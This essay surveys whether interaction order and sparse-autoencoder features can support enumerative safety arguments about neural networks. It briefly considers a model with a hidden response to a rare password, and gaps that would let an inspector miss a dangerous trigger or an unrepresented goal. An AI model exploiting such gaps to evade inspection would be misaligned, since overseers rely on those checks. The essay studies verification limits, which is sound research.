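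On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The models also differ in their training data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of adding up concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this effect more directly by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. They concluded that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

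The training includes two measures against leakage. For much of training, the true concept labels often replace the predicted strengths, and a penalty discourages linear correlation between the known and unknown parts. Leakage can still occur, because the model relies entirely on its own predicted strengths by the end of training, and removing correlations is not enough. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to have uncorrelated concepts and could still predict one concept from the representation of another.

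Steerling is first-order in its selected concepts and the residual, but it has no comparable limit on the order of interactions between tokens. Every concept strength depends on h, which the network computes from all the text available to it. The selection step also makes concepts interact, because a concept that grows stronger can push another out of the top 32 and into the residual. Producing a sentence takes many steps, each depending on the tokens already chosen. The sum explains the score of one token, whereas a behaviour such as lying usually spans many tokens.

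## Why every function is first-order in some set of features

Steerling's token scores are sums over concepts because Guide Labs designed the model's last step that way. But if we can choose the units freely, we can write any function as a sum of one-unit terms. The quickest proof uses the function's output as the only unit. The encoder computes h = f(x), and the head returns h unchanged. The head depends only on h, so the model is first-order in h. All interactions among the original inputs happen inside the encoder.

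The last step of a standard classifier computes each class score as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, just as a linear head does with concepts. ResNet-50, the network that Brendel and Bethge modified, has 2,048 such features, and its class scores are exactly first-order in them. The same is true of every network with a linear final layer, even before training, so this property doesn't distinguish one such network from another.

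### Adding up curves of weighted sums

Suppose the encoder may compute only linear features, meaning weighted sums of the inputs. A network with one hidden layer has the form

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j), summed over the hidden neurons j,

where w_j · x is a weighted sum of the inputs and σ is a fixed curve, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each term depends on the single number w_j · x, so the network is an additive model of linear features.

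*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) surveys what such networks can represent. Cybenko proved in 1989 that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any accuracy if σ is continuous and S-shaped. Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that any continuous σ works unless it is a polynomial. Additive models of learned linear features can therefore approximate any continuous function on such a region.

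The product of two numbers has order two in x₁ and x₂, but it is also a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

If u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the product x₁x₂ equals u²/4 − v²/4, which has order one in u and v. Conversely, the product uv has order two in u and v but equals x₁² − x₂², which has order one in x₁ and x₂. Both pairs contain the same information, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

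Longer products need more features. For three numbers, a similar identity uses four sums:

The product x₁x₂x₃ is a third-order interaction in the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, but it is first-order in four features that are sums and differences of those inputs, because it can be written as a sum of terms that each depend on only one feature: 24x₁x₂x₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ + (x₁ − x₂ − x₃)³.

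The version for n numbers uses 2ⁿ⁻¹ sums, or 524,288 for a product of 20 numbers.

The parity of n bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, has order n in the bits. But it depends only on their sum s, so it has order one in s. A network with n hidden neurons can compute it as

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …,

a curve that zigzags between 0 and 1. Changing the units makes this function much easier to check. For 100 bits, the curve has only 101 points, whereas a table of all inputs would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

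Every function of n bits has order one in a single feature, a weighted sum of the bits. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sum is the number the bits spell in binary. Each input gives a different number, so any function of the bits is also a function of that number. Its curve has 2ⁿ points, generally in no simple pattern, and plotting it amounts to listing the output for every input. Parity is easier to check from the number of 1s because its curve in that feature is simple, but interaction order does not measure how simple a curve is.

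This trick relies on the inputs being discrete. When they can be any real numbers in a range, no fixed number of linear features is enough. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, states that with two or more inputs, for any continuous activation function and any limit on the number of different weighted sums, there is a continuous function that one-hidden-layer networks within the limit cannot approximate arbitrarily well. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite functions, constructed by Eldan and Shamir in 2016, that need exponentially many neurons in one hidden layer but only polynomially many in two.

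### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

A one-hidden-layer network needs linear features that suit the function, and usually more of them for greater accuracy. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem removes both requirements by allowing features that are not linear. For n inputs between 0 and 1, with n at least two, there are continuous curves φ_qp, chosen once and for all, such that every continuous function f is exactly

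f(x) = Σ Φ_q(z_q), summed over q from 1 to 2n + 1,

where z_q = Σ φ_qp(x_p), summed over the inputs p.

Only the outer curves Φ_q depend on f. The features z_q are the same for every function, and each is first-order in the inputs. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values, so 301,057 fixed features would be enough for every continuous function of such images. Ismailov explains that later work extended the theorem to discontinuous functions and showed that a single outer curve can replace all 2n + 1.

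A model can thus compute anything while being first-order in features that are fixed in advance and are themselves first-order in the inputs. Its complexity is in the curves. Schmidt-Hieber points out in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (2020) that the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth. According to *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025), the inner curves cannot in general be smooth. An analyst could plot every curve in such a model and still learn little about what it does.

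### Complicated functions from simple parts

Requiring every part of a model to be simple, in order to avoid such curves, also excludes very little. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that every efficiently computable function is "compositionally sparse". A function is efficiently computable if some program computes it in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. It is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many functions that each depend on at most a small, constant number of variables. These variables can be inputs or the results of earlier functions.

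Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, sets out the argument in terms of circuits:

1. Run the program on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the new content of a tape cell depends only on a few neighbouring cells and the machine's internal state.
2. Write the state of the tape after each step as a row of a table. Each entry is then a function of a few entries in the row above.
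3. Encode the entries as bits, and compute each one with a few logic gates that have at most three inputs. A polynomial number of steps needs only a polynomial number of gates.
4. To turn the circuit into a neural network, replace each gate with a small network of constant size.

Each gate has order at most three, but orders can multiply when one layer feeds into the next. Poggio's example is the product of eight numbers,

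((x₁x₂)(x₃x₄))((x₅x₆)(x₇x₈)).

The product of eight numbers can be computed with seven multiplications in three layers. Each multiplication has order two, but the whole product has order eight. Ten such layers would reach order 1,024. If every number is 1 or −1, the product is another form of parity, since it is −1 exactly when an odd number of factors are −1. For these inputs, the zigzag formula needs only eight neurons, so Poggio's claim that a shallow network would need exponentially many is too strong.

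Even the gates can be nonlinear functions of sums. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND of two bits, which is 1 only when both are 1. Every neuron in an ordinary feedforward network applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and that sum is first-order in those outputs. Requiring low order at every layer therefore doesn't rule out any efficient computation, because the complexity comes from the number of neurons and the connections between them.

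Understanding each part of a system may not show what the whole can do, which is a problem for any safety argument that checks parts one at a time. A gate with three inputs has eight input combinations, so a computer could quickly list everything that each gate in a million-gate circuit can do. The list would not show whether any input to the whole circuit makes its final output 1, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that answers this question for every circuit. If an output of 1 meant a dangerous action, an inspector could understand every gate and still not know whether any input would trigger it.

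The theorem shows that suitable circuits exist, but not that training finds them. Danhofer and colleagues note that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples. Trained networks may therefore compute a more limited range of functions, but being built from simple parts does not alone guarantee that they do.

### Features that already contain the interaction

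Suppose that a network has two yes-or-no features, a and b, and outputs their exclusive-or, which has order two. If we add c = a xor b to the list of features, the output is just c and has order one in a, b and c. The AND of a and b also becomes first-order, because

ab = (a + b − c)/2.

In fact, every function of a and b is now a constant plus a weighted sum of a, b and c.

The new feature is redundant because a and b determine it, and this makes the order ambiguous. On every possible input, c equals a + b − 2ab, so the output has both a first-order formula and a second-order one. The two formulas differ only for combinations such as a = b = c = 1, which no input produces. An experimenter could set the three features to such a combination inside the network to find out which formula the later layers compute, but the network never reaches that state in normal use.

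Choosing features to get the lowest possible order favors long lists of features. With 100 yes-or-no features, adding the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs makes every second-order function first-order. Adding the ANDs of all larger sets as well makes every function first-order, but the list then has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 features, and the combinations still need checking as features instead of interactions.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network could compute the ANDs of many pairs of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, as long as only a few features are active at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 from their sum before applying ReLU, so its output is positive only when at least two features in the subset are active. The network can then estimate the AND of two particular features by averaging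 the outputs of all neurons that receive both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, most output zero, and the average stays close to zero. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that the network can reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations because few features are active together.

If the error and the maximum number of active features are fixed, the number of neurons needed for m features grows only like a power of log m, while the number of feature pairs grows like m². If the features themselves are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly like the square root of m.

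These growth rates describe very large networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons before any constant factor, about five times the number of pairs. The proof therefore does not guarantee a saving at that size, although a better construction might achieve one.

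Computing features takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. Such a network needs at least on the order of √N neurons to be able to compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs, because its weights have to specify which ANDs to compute. Storing which of N features are active takes only on the order of log N neurons, if few are active at once.

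There is limited evidence that training finds shared computations of this kind. The 2026 survey describes experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions. When they trained it to minimise squared error, it computed only half of the functions. When they penalised large errors more heavily, it used five to seven neurons for each function, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions.

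Hänni and colleagues prove that one can almost certainly read off every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Being able to read off "a and b" from a trained network therefore does not show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

The freedom to choose features also affects attempts to work out which algorithm a network follows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network's internal states behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. In one task, the network completes sentences. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

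The test has three steps:

1. An invertible function, called an alignment map, rewrites the activations of one layer as a new list of numbers. The researchers assign some of these numbers to the algorithm's variable.
2. They run the network on two texts and copy the assigned numbers from one run into the other.
3. They convert the result back into activations, let the network finish, and check whether it gives the same output as the algorithm does when they change its variable in the same way.

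Researchers train the map to make the outputs match as often as possible, then measure how often they match on other examples.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task if the map can be any invertible function. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Each layer must give different activations for different inputs and be able to lead to every output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps. The activations then identify the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would do and select activations that produce the right output.

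In experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the researchers could match networks to the algorithm even when the networks could not do the task. With non-linear maps, the match reached 100% on models with random weights. The researchers could also match the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly from the start. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, non-linear maps matched a small untrained network to the algorithm more than 80% of the time.

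An untrained network has not learned to complete these sentences, so the algorithm must have come from the map. The map did the same job as an encoder that computes f(x) and leaves the head nothing to compute.

Maps that exist in theory may be hard to find. For one algorithm in the equality task, even the non-linear maps matched only about half the time, perhaps because they were too small. On the sentence task, a map trained with one set of names also did poorly on texts with other names.

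Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because unrestricted maps can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, while linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which suggests the maps were detecting something the model had learned.

### Limiting the encoder

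These results suggest that, despite the triviality argument, a claim about order may be informative about a model if it comes with a limit on how the encoder computes the units. The encoder might have to be linear, local, small or fixed in advance, and these limits exclude very different sets of encoders.

Linearity has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But requiring linearity alone restricts an encoder of raw inputs only weakly, because one-hidden-layer networks are already first-order in linear features. Limiting the number of features and the complexity of the curves as well makes the restriction stronger.

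Even inside a trained network, linear maps can find units that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose one direction in its activations separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction controls the verb. A linear map can combine the two into one number. If we copy that number from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the activation also moves along the verb direction, which makes "are" more likely. The model then appears to use plural verbs for women, which it never does in normal use.

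They created this illusion in Pythia-1b and found a similar one in a more plausible case. Researchers had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B uses a variable for the carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. Under a linear map, two coordinates seemed to control this variable. But removing both lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them, unless other parts of the network compensated for the loss.

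The result is a reason to check where ordinary inputs lie before changing anything. In the test of the model's real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs, but in the two illusions the ordinary inputs did not lie in the corresponding regions.

Restricting linear maps more strictly helps only partly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that cannot make a vector longer, which excludes the amplification that the *Parasite Features* proof uses for general linear maps. But *Parasite Features* also proves a similar result, under stricter conditions, for rotations, which never change a vector's length.

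Locality limits the model's order in pixels, as it did for patches. If each unit depends on at most q pixels and the head has order k, the model has order at most kq in pixels. Such a model cannot compute the parity of an image with more than kq black-or-white pixels. However, the triviality argument still applies within a patch.

The limit must also apply to the whole computation from the raw input to the units, because layers that each combine only a few neighbouring values can together combine many. Three layers of pairwise products, for example, combine eight inputs. Danhofer and colleagues credit the success of convolutional networks partly to filters that each cover a small patch of the layer below, but after enough layers a single value can depend on the whole image.

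The number of bits needed to describe the encoder and the head together is a better measure of size than the number of units the encoder produces, because the binary-number trick turns any number of bits into one unit. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n bits, so describing an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits. For 20 inputs, that is 1,048,576 bits, so a limit of 10,000 bits would exclude nearly all of these functions.

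However, efficient computations are exactly those with small circuits, so a size limit that grows polynomially with the input allows all of them. A limit is most useful when it is far below the size of the original network. In the parity example, the encoder is one sum and the head is a regular zigzag, so a person can check both. An encoder with billions of parameters is too large for a person to check, even if its head only adds.

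Fixing the encoder in advance prevents anyone from designing it to compute a particular answer. But the Kolmogorov–Arnold features are also fixed, and they still allow every function because the outer curves are unrestricted. So the head must be limited too. For example, a model with 300 fixed features and a linear head cannot represent every function of ten bits, which would take 1,024 independent features, including a constant.

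When researchers have to learn the encoder from data, they can still freeze it before testing it on new inputs, but those inputs have to differ enough from the training examples. In the sentence task, the non-linear maps still matched almost perfectly on held-out texts, and they failed only when the test names differed from the training names.

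## Choosing the units for an enumerative-safety argument

A low interaction order limits how many combinations of units someone has to check, but it supports a claim about all of a model's behaviour only as part of a longer argument. Written out, that argument has four premises:

1. We can list all of the model's units.
2. The model's output is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k units.
3. We can check each term.
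4. If every term passes its check, the whole model is safe.

For the cat classifier, with patches as units, three of these premises are easy to establish. There are 64 patches, the score is by design a sum of 64 patch scores, and if no patch can score above 2, no image can score above 128. A patch score is hard to check because 16 pixels with 256 levels of grey can form about 3 × 10³⁸ different patches. Changing the units often just moves the difficulty to another premise. With pixels as units, a term that depends on one or two of them would be easy to check, but the classifier is not a sum of such terms.

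### Listing every unit

An image format or a tokenizer fixes the list of pixels, patches or tokens before anyone studies the model. But researchers have to find learned features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and the list they get depends on the choices they make.

One choice is the length of the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some length gives a list that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Each one approximates the layer's activation x by a sum,

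b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, summed over features i,

where b is constant, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction that represents it.

Because this is a sum, Leask and colleagues could "stitch" a feature from a longer list into a shorter one and check whether the approximation improved. An improvement meant that the feature carried information the shorter list lacked. The approximation got worse when the shorter list already covered that information, because the sum then counted it twice. Features that helped tended to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the shorter list (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-shortest list had no counterpart among the 768 in the shortest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The squared error fell from 2.72 for the shortest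 list to 1.14 for the longest and was still falling, so even 98,304 features did not capture everything in one layer of a small model.

However, the directions in a longer list can be partly rebuilt from a shorter one, so the longer list is not simply more complete. Leask and colleagues also trained a "meta-autoencoder" that rewrites one autoencoder's 49,152 directions as sums of directions from a list of 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features may contain something the parts miss.

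The list also depends on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that were identical except for these starting values. They paired the features of two lists and counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions that activate the features and for the directions the features add to the sum. Two lists of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two lists of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine Pythia lists, about 35% of the features in a list appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose point out that hoping to enumerate all features seems to presuppose a single objective list, and conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful decomposition instead.

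Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the best case for learned features. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The higher figure probably reflects the shorter lists and a looser matching rule, which compared only the directions in the sum. Removing some of the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

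The individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space, so the features were not just noise. Similarly, the numbers x₁ and x₂ describe the same plane as their sum and difference, but with different axes. One could therefore merge the unstable features into a single unit that reappears across runs. That unit would be a long list of numbers, as hard to read as a patch, and the count would no longer include any interactions inside it.

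An enumerative argument must include the unstable features, even if they have little effect on average. These features activate rarely and often respond to surface patterns, such as particular word fragments. If a model had a hidden response to one rare password, the feature that detects the password could look much like one of them.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. About 20 were active at a time, some far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder, each with room for exactly 3,200 features, all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed nearly all of the rare ones. When every feature was equally common,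 the most successful type recovered 99.9%, so a nearly complete list is possible under favourable conditions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures of quality would reveal a poor list of features. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, they trained autoencoders whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. Automatic descriptions predicted with 88% accuracy when these features would activate, compared with 90% for a normally trained autoencoder. The constraint still leaves room for some learning, and directions that could not move at all gave a much worse approximation of the activations. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar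 behaviour does not guarantee that two autoencoders have learned the same features.

A good approximation and readable features are the main signs that an enumerative-safety argument has a complete list, but both can occur when most of the list is missing.

### Lower order from a longer list

Lewis Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives a small example of how the length of a feature list affects interaction order. Suppose a model represents shapes that are red, green or blue and are circles, squares or triangles. A list of six features, one for each colour and one for each form, can describe all of them, and so can a list of nine, one for each combination.

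Suppose the model's output is 1 only for a blue square. With six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, the output is the product of "blue" and "square", which has order two. With nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, the output is the feature "blue square", which has order one. As with adding ANDs to a list of features, this saves no work, because there are nine combinations to check either way.

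Training tends to favour the longer list because, as Leask and colleagues explain, sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. A blue square activates two features in the short list but only one in the long list. A first-order result may therefore come partly from the training objective. Smith compares making ever longer lists to naming every number separately, which may be precise but misses how numbers relate to each other.

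We therefore learn little from an interaction order unless we also know the number of units and the number of forms each term can take. The table gives these counts for three kinds of unit. The first two rows describe a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Units | Number | Pairs | Sets of three | Forms one pair can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50,176 | 1.26 billion | 21 trillion | 65,536 |
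| Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 196 | 19,110 | 1.2 million | about 10¹²³³ |
| Learned features | 34 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 4, if each is only on or off |

Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number of pairs by a factor of about 66,000, though it lets each pair take vastly more values. A computer could enumerate all the pair terms of a model with order two in pixels, since 1.26 billion tables of 65,536 entries each make about 82 trillion entries. But such a model would probably classify poorly, because BagNets needed patches of 1,089 pixels to come close to VGG-16.

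The case for using learned features as units is stronger than the number of possible pairs suggests, because few features are active at once. In the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, 64 features were active at each token, so only 2,016 of the 134 million possible pairs were active. This makes a particular output much easier to explain. To support a claim about all inputs, though, we would also have to know which of the other pairs could ever be active together.

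Premise 2 also has a gap for learned features. The autoencoder describes one layer's activation as a sum of features, but later layers can combine those features in any way, so the sum does not limit the interaction order of the model's output.

### Checking one term

To check a term, we have to understand its units well enough to tell a harmful effect from a harmless one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares several kinds of unit on this basis. An image patch usually has a few related readings, such as the shape, colour or texture of a dog's ear. A token can have several unrelated roles. In an argument that Socrates is mortal because all humans are, the token "Socrates" is a name, the subject of a premise and part of a logical pattern. We cannot tell from the token's score which of these roles mattered.

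This objection is stronger against explaining ordinary language models with tokens than against counting in tokens. If a model were first-order in tokens, "Socrates" would have one score whatever its role in the sentence, and a person could look it up. Its roles differ only because the model combines it with other tokens, so the ambiguity is a sign of a high interaction order.

Zhang and Wang argue that learned features can be better units because training can shape them to fit human concepts. But when they evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders, they found that the features with the largest share of total activation were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten most frequently active features typically made up about 8% of the activation on an input, even in lists of thousands of features. Averaging interpretability over the whole list, as many evaluations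 do, gives little weight to the features that matter most.

A feature with a convincing name can also fail to activate on texts that fit the name. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at texts that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that these texts do not show how reliably the feature activates on similar ones. They measure this reliability by having a language model write new texts with the same properties and checking whether the feature activates on them. If a feature called "threats" activates on only half of all threats, checking the feature's effects leaves the other half unexamined.

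Smith's more basic objection is that naming a feature puts off explaining how the network computes it. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" is only a partial explanation. The feature might detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar. Both versions would activate on the same Arabic texts and get the same name, but a letter detector would also respond to Persian, which uses nearly the same letters. To know what a term does on all inputs, we have to know how the encoder works.

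Smith also doubts that everything a system does has a corresponding feature. A chess program may prefer one move because it has searched 200 moves ahead. The program stores the decision somewhere, but may not represent the reasons for it. A bacterium likewise behaves as if it had the goal of reproducing, without representing that goal anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find such a literal search inside a language model and uses the chess example only to show that such behaviour is possible. If a model could pursue a goal without representing it, we could check every feature and still miss the goal.

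In the comments on the essay, one reader said that existing methods cannot distinguish a network that isn't made of simple features from one whose features people cannot understand. Smith agreed that these are separate possibilities and wanted experiments to distinguish them. Either would undermine premise 3. Another reader suggested that one reason to expect simple features is that giving each property its own direction helps a layer that has to both combine several properties and make decisions about them. Smith considered this an empirical question and thought the best evidence for such directions was the many convincing examples researchers had found.

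Smith also argued that if a true list of features existed, large or well-tuned autoencoders should converge on it. Smith knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. Korznikov and colleagues later reported 99.9% recovery, which is some evidence of such convergence, though it required equally common features and a list of the right length.

The objection is much weaker if the aim is to find problems. Smith accepts that researchers have found many real features and that these features may be a perfectly good way to find examples of worrying behaviour. One feature that controls a harmful response is enough to show that the response exists, but showing that no such response exists requires a complete list of features.

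### From safe terms to a safe model

Even if every term passes its check, the terms still have to add up to something safe. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, show when this step works. They compare a model with a trusted reference model, such as a medical scoring system that doctors have used for decades, and look for the input on which the two differ most. They call this difference the maximum deviation. The search covers every input the model might receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

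The search is easy for an additive model if the units can vary independently. The largest possible value of the sum is then

max [f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)] = max f₁(x₁) + … + max fₙ(xₙ).

The left side cannot exceed the right, because no term can exceed its own maximum. The two sides are equal if a single input can give every unit its worst value. For 100 units with ten possible values each, finding the worst case takes 1,000 evaluations, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. The same method finds the lowest value. It also works if the model converts the sum into a probability, as long as a higher sum always gives a higher probability.

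Here, quantities vary independently if every combination of their allowed values is possible, even if some combinations are rare. Height and weight can meet this condition even though they are correlated.

If some combinations are impossible, the right side is only an upper bound. Take f = x₁ − x₂, where both units are bits that are always equal. Maximizing each term separately gives x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a bound of 1, but the true output is always 0. Wei and colleagues mention a case from census data, where a method that treats the columns as independent may consider a person who is both male and a wife. Such a bound still proves safety if it is low enough, but if it is too high, we don't know whether the model is dangerous or the worst case is impossible.

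For the cat classifier, the worst case would be an image of 64 ear tips, or whatever patch scores highest. If an attacker can submit any image, the patches vary independently and this worst case can occur. If the classifier receives only ordinary photographs, the sum of the patch maxima is just an upper bound on the score. For a BagNet, the sum may be only an upper bound even against an attacker, because neighbouring patches share pixels and may not be able to reach their maximum scores at the same time.

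Wei and colleagues tested their method on a simplified mortgage-approval task, comparing a more flexible additive model with a reference decision tree that had eight possible outcomes. Because the tree's output is constant within each outcome, finding the maximum deviation over all possible inputs takes only 16 searches, one for the highest and one for the lowest additive score in each outcome. In the cases where the additive model's score most exceeded the tree's, applicants' debt payments were more than 52% of their income, but they had requested preapproval, which the additive model weighted heavily. On census data, the method found a strange dip in the curve for capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, which may be an artefact.

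All four premises hold reasonably well in these examples. The units are a short list of named columns, the model is additive by design, and each term is a curve that people can inspect. But safety here only means staying close to the reference. Wei and colleagues stress that a large deviation may be an improvement, since the reference can be too simple. If the reference has a dangerous flaw, a model with the same flaw would look safe.

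Finding a model's maximum from the maxima of its terms is harder at order two, even when the units vary independently. Suppose a model of three bits adds 1 for every pair of bits that differ. Each of the three pair terms has a maximum of 1, so adding the maxima gives a bound of 3. But if the first bit differs from the second and the second from the third, the first and third must be equal, so the true maximum is 2. Because the terms share units, one setting of the units may not maximize every term. Finding the exact maximum for an arbitrary set of pairs is the maximum-cut problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

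Learned features do not vary independently, because the same input determines all of them and only a few can be active at once. The limit on active features makes the bound tighter. Steerling, for example, keeps at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token. If we knew the maximum contribution of each concept and of the residual, we could bound a token's score by adding the 32 largest maximums among the known concepts, the 128 largest among the unknown concepts, and the residual's maximum.

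A sparse autoencoder added to an existing network has a further problem, because its sum only approximates the network's activation. Wei and colleagues consider what happens if someone checks a simpler proxy in place of the real model. The maximum deviation of the model from the reference is at most

(largest gap between model and proxy) + (largest gap between proxy and reference).

Checking the proxy limits only the second gap. The first gap is a worst case over all inputs and can be as hard to find as the original maximum deviation. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees a limit on it. The usual test for sparse autoencoders measures an average instead. When Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with the approximation from their longest list, they recovered 98% of the predictive performance lost by setting the activations to zero. The approximation could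 still leave out what matters on a rare input.

### Four choices of unit

The table compares four possible sets of units for the argument. The last set includes the units of every layer, from the raw input to the output.

| Units | Is the list complete? | Can people read a unit? | Do the units vary independently? | How hard is one term to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Yes | Table columns, yes; single pixels or letters, hardly | Often | Easy at low order, but accurate image and text models need high orders |
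| Patches or tokens | Yes | Patches and words, mostly | Separate patches, yes; overlapping patches, no; tokens, partly | Hard for patches, easy for single tokens |
| Learned features | Unknown | Often | No | Easy to plot, but hard to trace back to the input |
| Units of every layer | Yes | Rarely | Only in the input layer | Easy, but the results are hard to combine |

Raw inputs are the best choice when they are few and have clear meanings, as in the mortgage example. They are also what an attacker can change, so a worst case over raw inputs could occur in practice. For photographs or long texts, the interaction order that accurate models need is too high for the argument to establish much.

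Tokens and words work best when every term fits in a dictionary, as in Singh and colleagues' phrase classifier if it ignores unknown phrases. A person can then inspect the most extreme scores. The highest score sets an upper limit on the total for a text of a given length, although phrases overlap and may not all reach that score together. Tokens also do not vary quite independently, because a tokenizer that always joins "a" with "b" never outputs a separate "a" followed by a separate "b".

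For patches, the best case is checking the patch classifier separately. Its input is much smaller than the whole model's, so methods that cannot handle a full image might still handle a patch. The chest X-ray classifier's patches have 4,096 pixels each, one sixty-fourth of the full image, but that is still far too many to try every combination.

Terms are easiest to interpret when the units are learned features. A claim such as "no feature for deception takes part in this circuit" is closer to what people want to know than any claim about pixels. But it covers only a particular list of features, and the encoder that computes them remains unchecked.

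### Counting layer by layer

A layer-by-layer count treats each layer's outputs as the next layer's units and adds up the terms of every layer, including the encoder's. No choice of features can hide an interaction, because the count includes the steps that compute those features.

Poggio's product of eight numbers can take less work to enumerate layer by layer than all at once. If the numbers are bits, a table of the whole product has 256 rows, while the seven multiplications in its three layers need tables of four rows each, or 28 rows in total.

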